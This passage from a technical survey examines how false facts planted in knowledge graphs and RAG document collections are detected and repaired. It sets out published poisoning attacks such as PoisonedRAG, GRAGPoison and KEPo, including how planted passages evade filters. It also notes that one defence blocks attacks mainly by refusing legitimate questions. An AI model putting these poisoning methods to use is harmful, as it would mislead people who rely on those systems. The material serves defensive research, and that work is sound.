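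Quarantine keeps a triple and its provenance in a separate store that the retriever can't read. It is probably the safest default for new triples because reviewers can easily reverse a mistake, but they have to keep up with the queue, which an attacker can fill cheaply. In a test on false news articles, *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that checking an article with an AI agent cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating it. Triples are shorter than articles, so the ratio may differ, but a limit on pending triples per account would still be sensible.

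Lowering a flagged triple's weight helps only if the retriever uses the weight. If the graph lists both Warsaw and Kraków as a person's birthplace, the retriever can use the weights to choose which one to include in the prompt. But if an obscure chemist's only recorded birthplace is false, the retriever has nothing better to return. The language model also can't take the weight into account unless the prompt includes it.

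Showing both values with their sources works well for real disagreements, such as two biographies that give different birth years. The model can then include the disagreement in its answer. But if an attacker injected one of the values only to cast doubt on the other, showing both achieves that goal.

Another option, from databases, is consistent query answering. *Knowledge Graph Repair* (David, 2024) describes it as answering from a consistent subset of the data without resolving the conflict. In its strict form, the system gives only answers that hold whichever conflicting triple it ignores. If the graph lists both Warsaw and Kraków as Curie's city of birth, the system gives no city but can still answer that she was born in Poland. An attacker who injects the Kraków triple can't make the system answer "Kraków", but can stop it from answering "Warsaw".

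### How automatic deletion can remove true facts

David gives the example of a student with two ID numbers in a graph that allows only one. Deleting either number satisfies the constraint. A program that deletes one automatically needs a rule for choosing, and an attacker who adds Kraków as Curie's second birthplace can exploit each of the obvious rules:

- If the program keeps the newest value, Kraków replaces Warsaw immediately.
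- If it keeps the oldest, an attacker who adds Kraków first can block the true value.
- If it deletes both, one false triple is enough to erase a true one.
- If it keeps the value with the better plausibility score, Kraków may win, especially if the attacker has added supporting triples.

Automatic deletion also undermines any restriction on who may delete triples, because anyone who can add a conflicting triple can get a true one deleted.

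One false triple can lead to the deletion of many true ones. Suppose a rule forbids births in a city before its founding, and the graph has no founding date for Warsaw. An attacker adds 1900 as the founding date. Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, so her birthplace triple now breaks the rule, as do those of everyone else born there before 1900. A program that deletes every birthplace triple that breaks the rule would remove them all.

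A safer policy is to quarantine the new triple and leave the stored ones alone until someone reviews the conflict. The operator can also make vetted triples read-only, an option David proposes for repair programs, and halt any clean-up that would remove an unusually large number of triples. These measures also protect false triples already in the graph, so reviewers still need a way to remove them.

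### Repairs that satisfy the schema but not the facts

A repair program changes an invalid graph until it meets the constraints. Many programs try to make as few changes as possible, but if a graph lists both Warsaw and Kraków as Curie's birthplace, deleting either one is an equally small change, so counting changes doesn't show which is false.

Lin, Fierro and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Diagnostic Framework for Graph Repair Systems*, measured how often a valid repair is also the right one. They started with valid graphs describing building equipment, a university and units of measurement, then broke one constraint at a time and gave the broken graphs to several repair systems.

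| Repair system | Test graphs | Constraints satisfied | Original graph restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic program seeking the fewest changes | Buildings | 97.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with the best prompt | Buildings | 91.7% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with the best prompt | All three | 91.4% | 58.6% |
| Neural network trained on Wikidata edits | All three | 10.4% | 8.4% |

The logic program didn't finish the larger graphs within 30 minutes. It also couldn't make some of the right repairs. In one example, a paper had lost the link to its reviewer, and the schema required every reviewer to have a phone number. The program satisfied the schema by making up a phone number for someone who didn't qualify as a reviewer, instead of linking the paper to a person who did.

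These language models date from January 2025 or earlier, but a newer test found a similar gap. *Selective Retrieval Routing for Multi-Violation Knowledge Graph Repair* (Lin, Fierro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent based on Google's Gemma 4 repaired graphs of two buildings after 2 to 35 injected changes. Only 17 of 2,400 runs left an invalid graph. But without outside documents, the agent's edits matched the correct ones with an F1 score of only 0.49 to 0.66, depending on the test set.

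Outside documents helped with some repairs and harmed others. In one building, they raised the F1 score by a median of 0.36 for facts that engineers usually write down, such as what a sensor measures. They lowered it by 0.13 for links that exist mainly because of how the schema represents equipment. For example, one damper had lost the link to its connection point. Without documents, the agent searched the graph for "Damper 14" and found the existing point. With them, it searched for terms from the documents, found nothing and created a duplicate. Repairs also used many tokens, typically 245,000 to 426,000 per case even without documents.

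Both studies tested only errors that break a constraint. A repair program has no reason to change a false triple that satisfies the schema.

A repair program can also introduce an injected fact. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model repairs an extracted graph until it passes SHACL validation. In one case, a training run had no dataset listed, and the model added one using the SHACL report and the original sources. If a schema required every person to have a birthplace and the only source were an attacker's page, a similar pipeline could add the false birthplace and stop because the graph would then be valid.

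Replacing a false value with the true one is a separate task. *An assertion and alignment correction framework for large scale knowledge bases* presents a method for correcting triples already known to be wrong. It looks for replacement entities with similar names or meanings, estimates how likely each resulting triple is, and checks it against constraints mined from the graph. If no candidate seems likely, it reports that it found no correction. The method suits accidental mix-ups between similar names, but an attacker's false value needn't resemble the true one.

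### Signs of a failing filter

One sign of trouble is a rising override rate, the share of flagged triples that reviewers release after review. If it rises from 20% to 60%, the filter's precision has fallen from about 80% to 40%, assuming the reviewers are right. The cause could be a new kind of honest edit or a change of language model. It could also be an attacker who submits many odd but true facts, hoping that the operator will loosen the threshold.

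A low override rate can be misleading too, because tired reviewers may confirm every flag. The operator can test for this by adding triples with known answers to the queue. Overrides also reveal only false alarms, so someone has to check a sample of accepted triples to find what the filter misses.

Another sign is a cluster of edits around one entity. An attacker who wants Kraków to look plausible might also add a school, an employer and a sibling there. News events, such as a scientist winning a Nobel Prize, cause similar bursts, but those edits usually come from many established accounts and cite several sources. A patient attacker can spread the edits over months, so the operator needs to count edits over long periods as well as by day.

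Flags may also be concentrated in a few relations, often because the constraint is wrong, as in some of the Wikidata cases. If a relation that used to pass suddenly starts to fail, the operator should first check for recent changes to its constraint and to the classes it uses. If a bad constraint stays in place, reviewers may get used to approving everything it flags, including an injected fact.

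## Whether false facts are easier to detect in a graph than in text

An attacker who wants a question-answering system to give Kraków as Marie Curie's birthplace can plant a false triple in a graph or a false passage in a collection of documents. Operators usually choose between graphs and documents for reasons such as cost, but the choice also affects how easily they can detect the false fact.

### The cases for and against structure

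A graph keeps every claim about Marie Curie in one place, so a rule allowing one birthplace per person exposes any conflict between birthplaces. To find the same conflict in documents, a program has to recognise that "a native of Kraków" contradicts "born in Warsaw". Each relation in a graph can also be checked against the classes, dates and related facts expected for it, while ordinary text has no such restrictions on what a sentence can link.

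A triple has no style, argument or context to help a detector, whereas a planted passage might have an odd tone, a weak explanation or a date that doesn't fit the rest of the page. The false triple (Marie Curie, born in, Kraków) differs from the true one only in the identifier for the city. An attacker can also use a published schema to see which classes are acceptable, and a type check still leaves thousands of false birthplaces to choose from.

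Conflicts are also harder to detect than they look. A program can find one only if the graph already contains the true value, under the same relation and the same identifier for Curie. To find conflicts between two graphs, it must first work out which triples are comparable, because the graphs may measure film lengths or abbreviate addresses differently. *Full Triple Matcher* (2025) presents a method to identify similar or conflicting triples across two graphs and reports finding no earlier method that does so directly.

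Much of the argument that false facts are easier to detect in a graph also assumes a schema, which GraphRAG often lacks. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a graph stores its entities and relations entirely as text written by a language model. The model might record the same person as "born in" Warsaw and "native of" Kraków, and a rule allowing only one "born in" value would then miss the conflict. An operator can impose a schema by giving the model a fixed list of classes and relations and checking its output against shapes, but facts that don't fit the list may be lost.

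### How well filters catch planted passages

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes the attack that most text filters are tested on. For each target question, the attacker adds five passages to the collection. Each passage opens with the question, such as "Where was Marie Curie born?", so that the retriever will find it. The rest is a short text, written by GPT-4, that supports the wrong answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. In a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, it gave the attacker's answer 95% of the time.

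Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, can expose garbled text, but GPT-4's prose scored much like the genuine passages. In *ADMIT* (2025), which presents an attack on fact-checking systems, a perplexity filter did worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.23, because the planted passages tended to look more natural to the model than the real ones.

A filter that removed exact duplicates had no effect on PoisonedRAG's success, because GPT-4 had worded every passage differently.

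Newer filters look for other signs of poisoning. RAGuard, from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), measures perplexity in parts of a passage and flags passages that resemble the question too closely. RAGDefender, from *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), and the first stage of the TrustRAG filter look for groups of suspiciously similar passages. Consistency filters compare the retrieved passages and keep the largest group without contradictions, as *InceptionRAG* (2026) explains.

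Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, compared ten filters on the same retrieved passages. They ran the test once with PoisonedRAG's passages as its code inserts them, and once with only the opening question removed. The table shows some of the results for Natural Questions, along with a simple check for the question's exact words:

| Filter | Planted passages missed, with question | True passages flagged | Planted passages missed, without question | True passages flagged |
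|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Duplicates and near-duplicates | 67.8% | 0.5% | 98.9% | 0.9% |
| Consistency | 93.5% | 45.8% | 86.6% | 38.8% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 6.5% | 76.3% | 6.1% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 2.5% | 17.2% | 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 14.9% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
| Exact words of the question | 0% | 2.5% | 88.2% | 2.3% |

The simple check did as well as any filter until Kumar and Sahaym removed the question from the passages, which also quadrupled RAGuard's misses. The attacker loses little by leaving the question out, since the retriever still found 93% of the passages. A text filter's good result can therefore depend on how the tester made the false examples, much as with the graph detectors that lost accuracy on similar errors. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations and confirmed that eight used passages containing the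 question. Twelve of the 21 reported no false-alarm rate for the threshold in use.

RAGDefender and TrustRAG held up better, probably because five passages written for the same purpose still resemble one another. An attacker can avoid forming such a group by using CorruptRAG, which needs only one passage per question (*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2025). Padding also helps the attacker. When Kumar and Sahaym lengthened planted medical passages with shuffled words, TrustRAG's miss rate rose from 0% to 82.7%.

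Another recent filter removes passages that receive unusually high attention from the answering model. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) reports that the filter removed the planted passage in 86% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Kumar and Sahaym's survey lists the filter's false-alarm rate as 5% to 45%. It also notes that the test passages repeated the planted text twice, which is another artificial clue.

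The consistency filter's poor result is the best evidence in the table that structure helps. If the attacker's five passages agree and only one genuine passage answers the question, the filter keeps the attacker's passages because they form the largest consistent group, and it discards the genuine one. In a graph that allows one birthplace per person, a check can flag the conflict however many sources support each city. This check doesn't require interpreting sentences, so it can't misread them, but it also doesn't show which city is false.

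Having more true claims to compare against also helps with text. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded less often as the collection gained relevant true passages. In the original Natural Questions data, retrieval returns only one correct passage for most questions.

### How building a graph blunts a text attack

Liang and colleagues tried PoisonedRAG on plain text retrieval and on two systems that build a graph from text, Microsoft's GraphRAG and the lighter LightRAG. They then designed an attack on the graph's relations, GRAGPoison. Their questions required combining at least two facts. The table shows how often each attack led to a wrong answer:

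| Questions | PoisonedRAG, plain retrieval | PoisonedRAG, GraphRAG | PoisonedRAG, LightRAG | GRAGPoison, GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MuSiQue) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% | 75.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% | 96.4% |

Liang and colleagues explain the drop using a question about how to stop Stuxnet, a piece of malware. The correct answer depends on two facts: Stuxnet uses a technique called DLL injection, and a certain defence stops DLL injection. A PoisonedRAG passage omits the first fact and names the wrong defence. The language model that builds the graph may leave this claim out, or may describe the true account instead if both are in the same stretch of text. If the claim does enter the graph, the retriever may still miss it, because it is more likely to select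 well-connected entities and the wrong defence has few links.

GRAGPoison gets around both obstacles. The attacker uses a language model to find facts that the target questions share, such as the technique Stuxnet uses. The attacker then replaces that technique with another of the same type, process hollowing, so that one false relation affects every question that depends on it. To explain away the contradiction, the attacker adds text saying that Stuxnet switched techniques after a certain date because of an update. Further passages add five supporting entities linked to both Stuxnet and process hollowing, which makes the false relation look well connected.

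The claim about a later date was especially important, and removing it reduced the attack's success by an average of 18.3%. The trick suits facts that can change, such as a company's chief executive, but should work poorly for fixed facts such as birthplaces. A schema could mark "born in" as permanent and reject any claim that Curie's birthplace changed in 2024. GraphRAG has no such rule by default. The supporting entities might also expose the attack, since several new entities linked to the same two nodes form an unusual pattern. Liang and colleagues did not test either check.

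Their success rates count any wrong answer, which could include ordinary mistakes. In a stricter test, where the system had to give the attacker's chosen answer, GRAGPoison still succeeded for 74% to 95% of questions. It used less text than PoisonedRAG in the main test, but more on two of the four question sets in the stricter one. (Liang and colleagues describe the saving as 68% in one passage. Their largest saving in the main test is about 58%, from 179.7 to 74.8 tokens per question on geography, when Llama 3.1 wrote the planted text. With GPT-4o, it is 32%.)

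Most of the defences tested did little. Rewording the question lowered the attack's success by at most 2.9%, and letting the model draw on its own knowledge did so by at most 5.8%. Detection by perplexity had an AUC of 0.53 on text by GPT-4o, barely better than guessing. On text by the smaller Llama 3.1, a threshold that caught 80% of the planted passages also flagged 60% of the clean ones.

Trust labels worked much better. Liang and colleagues added a sentence to each passage rating its trustworthiness, with 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones. The attack's success rate on the general-knowledge questions fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. However, they already knew which passages were planted, while an operator would have to estimate each source's reliability, which is difficult for the reasons described in an earlier section.

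### Small edits and invented histories

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, considered an attacker who edits existing text, such as a Wikipedia article, instead of adding passages. Their program finds the part of the graph that most influences a target question, traces it back to the source text, and has GPT-4o rewrite a few passages there. For questions about *The Little Prince*, the attack succeeded 93.1% of the time. It changed an average of 155 of the book's 94,496 words, and the smallest edit changed 48, or under 0.06%. For two Wikipedia articles on financial crises, it succeeded about 90% of the time and changed an average of 325 words in one and 334 in the other. Each document was tested with only 20 to 30 questions.

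Wen and colleagues tested two filters on this attack. A perplexity filter caught 6% of the altered passages, and a language model asked to recognise tampering caught 12%. Only 14% of the passages the language model flagged had been altered. Both filters read the text alone. Comparing the document with an earlier version would reveal every changed word, but someone would still have to decide which changes were false.

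Their second attack damages the graph without adding a particular falsehood. It makes pronouns and names slightly ambiguous, so the program building the graph fails to match mentions of the same person. Changing 60 words in a long article on the Russo-Ukrainian War reduced GraphRAG's accuracy from 95% to 50%. Text filters again caught at most 10% of the altered passages. But only 28% of the graph's original links survived, so a comparison with the previous graph might have exposed the attack easily. The operator would first need to know how much two graphs built from the same unaltered text differ.

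Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, developed the idea of a false update further. Their program starts from a true fact and invents a sequence of dated events leading from it to the attacker's answer. It also invents an earlier background and a source, so that the false answer looks like the latest stage of a documented history. Chen and colleagues compared this attack with three others on six set-ups, including another graph-based system, HippoRAG 2. GraphRAG and LightRAG each have a local search, which looks for individual entities and relations, and a global search, which in GraphRAG uses summaries of whole regions of the graph. The figures are averages over three question sets:

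| Attack | Plain retrieval | GraphRAG, local | GraphRAG, global | LightRAG, local | LightRAG, global | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 79.8% | 40.1% | 10.7% | 33.1% | 27.2% | 45.6% |
| CorruptRAG | 79.9% | 54.1% | 18.7% | 57.8% | 42.3% | 52.4% |
| GRAGPoison | 79.5% | 53.8% | 10.7% | 49.1% | 36.9% | 46.9% |
| KEPo, one target at a time | 79.8% | 72.2% | 31.7% | 65.3% | 50.3% | 61.7% |

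Even the attacks designed for graphs succeeded more often against plain retrieval. GRAGPoison did worse in Chen and colleagues' test than in Liang and colleagues' main test, partly because Chen and colleagues counted only answers that supported the attacker's claim. Global search was the hardest to mislead, perhaps because a few planted passages have little influence on a summary of a large region of the graph.

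Chen and colleagues tested three defences against KEPo: rewording the question, instructing the model to ignore commands in retrieved text, and scanning that text for suspicious commands. At least 98.6% of the planted text got through, and the attack's success rate fell by less than one percentage point. But KEPo's passages contain false history rather than commands, so the last two defences didn't address them. None of the three checked whether a claim was true or conflicted with the graph.

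### Success, detection and effort

A low attack success rate doesn't mean that false facts are easy to detect, because attacks can fail for other reasons. If GraphRAG's extraction program skips the sentence about Kraków, the attack fails without any filter flagging it. The passage stays in the collection, and the false fact may enter the graph the next time the operator rebuilds it. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) observes that researchers usually evaluate defences by counting how many known attacks they stop, a count that includes attacks that failed for reasons other than detection.

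Refusals can also be mistaken for detection. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) describes attacks on a system that answers questions about British building rules, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. Some combinations of defences reduced the attack's success to zero, but one defence, which compared each answer with its cited evidence, did so largely by refusing to answer. Every combination that included it refused 69% to 80% of the attacked questions, and accuracy without an attack fell by up to 74 percentage points. In the main experiment, this defence never identified a contradiction, only answers it couldn't confirm.

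Word counts measure only part of an attacker's effort. Wen and colleagues' attacker needs permission to edit a trusted text, and getting it may be harder than publishing a new web page with ten times as many words. Chen and colleagues' attacker has to query the system first to learn its original answer.

| Study | Success | Detection | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG* | 97% on Natural Questions | Perplexity filter, with little success | Five passages per question |
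| Kumar and Sahaym | Not measured | Misses and false alarms for ten filters | Set in advance, at one or five passages per question in most tests |
| Liang and colleagues | 76–96% with GRAGPoison and text by GPT-4o | Perplexity filter, close to guessing on GPT-4o's text | 105–133 tokens per question with GPT-4o |
| Wen and colleagues | 90–93% with targeted edits | 6% and 12% of altered passages caught | 155–334 words changed on average |
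| Chen and colleagues | 32% (global) and 72% (local) on GraphRAG | At most 1.4% of planted text removed | Little gain beyond about 100 words per passage |
| He | 22% with a text attack, 15% with a graph attack | Not separated from refusals and blanket exclusion | Five passages per question |

The evidence that graphs resist attacks better than text is therefore about whether attacks succeed. The detection results come almost entirely from text filters. None of these studies ran an embedding detector or a mined rule on the triples an attack produced.

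### A matched comparison

No known published study has put the same false facts into a document collection and a graph and then compared the detection rates of matched filters. An experiment by He comes closest. It tested a text attack modelled on PoisonedRAG and a graph attack modelled on GRAGPoison, using the same LightRAG index, the same 150 questions and the same number of planted passages for both. The text attack succeeded on 33 questions and the graph attack on 22, the opposite of what He had predicted.

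This result favours the graph slightly, but the difference of 11 questions could be partly chance. Both attacks also added documents to the same graph-based system, so the experiment compares two ways of writing a false passage rather than two ways of storing a fact. One of He's defences used the graph's structure by checking its relations against a table of values from the official rules. But the defences affected one another so strongly that He could not isolate what each contributed.

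A direct comparison could start with 1,000 true facts that appear in both Wikipedia and Wikidata. For each one, the tester would choose a false value of the right class and confirm by hand that it is false. The tester would then write it both as a triple and as a passage. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) offers a model for the second step, since it describes false statements built from Wikidata relations and written in several styles. The same facts would go into four stores:

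| Store | How the false fact enters | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | As a passage | Detection from text alone |
| GraphRAG without a schema | As a passage, through extraction | The effect of turning text into a graph |
| GraphRAG with an imposed schema | As a passage, through extraction | The effect of constraints |
| Existing graph | As a direct edit | Detection without any text |

The tester would run versions of the same three checks on the text and the graph. A language model would compare the claim with the same outside documents, a source filter would use the same record of accounts and websites, and a conflict check would look for other values. For text, the conflict check would be a consistency filter across documents, and for the graph, it would be a limit on how many values a property can have. The tester could then add checks that work on only one of the two, such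 as perplexity for passages and embedding scores for triples, and measure how much they improve detection.

All the filters would need the same false-alarm rate, such as 1%, measured in facts instead of passages. If a planted passage contains one false fact and nine true ones, a tester who counts passages would record its removal as one correct decision, even though the system also loses nine true facts.

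The tester would also have to count the false facts that never enter the graph. Suppose extraction drops 300 of the 1,000 and a filter catches 350 of the remaining 700. Together they keep out 65% of the false facts, but the filter's recall is 50%. With 1,000 false facts, the margin of error for recall is at most about three percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large advantage for either the graph or the text.

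The attacker should have the same budget in every store and a chance to adapt to its filters. The facts should cover several subjects, because *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) argues that the difficulty of detection depends on the collection's subject matter. Results for famous and obscure people should be separate, with the same number of true claims available in each form.

### Keeping the passage with the triple

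An operator who builds a graph from documents can link each triple to its source passage, so that text filters can check the passage while shapes and rules check the triple. The passage may contain clues that extraction removes. For example, the triple (Stuxnet, uses, process hollowing) doesn't include when or why the malware changed, but the planted passage mentions an update on a certain date. A reviewer can look for an independent report of that update.

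Checking a triple against its own passage mainly catches extraction errors, since an attacker's passage will support the attacker's triple. It should cause few false alarms, because only 2.4% of the triples in *A Tale of Two Graphs* were anomalous. Comparing a graph with separately written sources produces far more mismatches. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the cases with a value to compare didn't fully agree with the answer in a table. Some differences came from newer or more precise values, so an operator who treated every mismatch as an attack would block many true facts.

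The system also has to keep the link to each source when it merges information. LightRAG combines what different documents contain about an entity into one description, which has no record of its sources. In He's test, a filter withheld the passages of a genuine amendment to the building rules because the amendment wasn't on the approved list. The amendment's wording still reached the language model through these descriptions in 14 of the 16 measurable cases. A planted passage can get through in the same way, so an operator who removes an attacker's page and its triples also has to rewrite every description that used the page.

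Existing graphs are harder to pair with text because many of their triples have no source passage. A program would have to find a suitable passage and match its claims to the graph. *Bridging Modalities and Transferring Knowledge* (2025) reports success in linking facts from text to their counterparts in a graph, but recognising that a fact has no counterpart remains an open problem. A program that fails to recognise this might match a sentence about Curie's years in Paris to her birthplace triple and report a false conflict.
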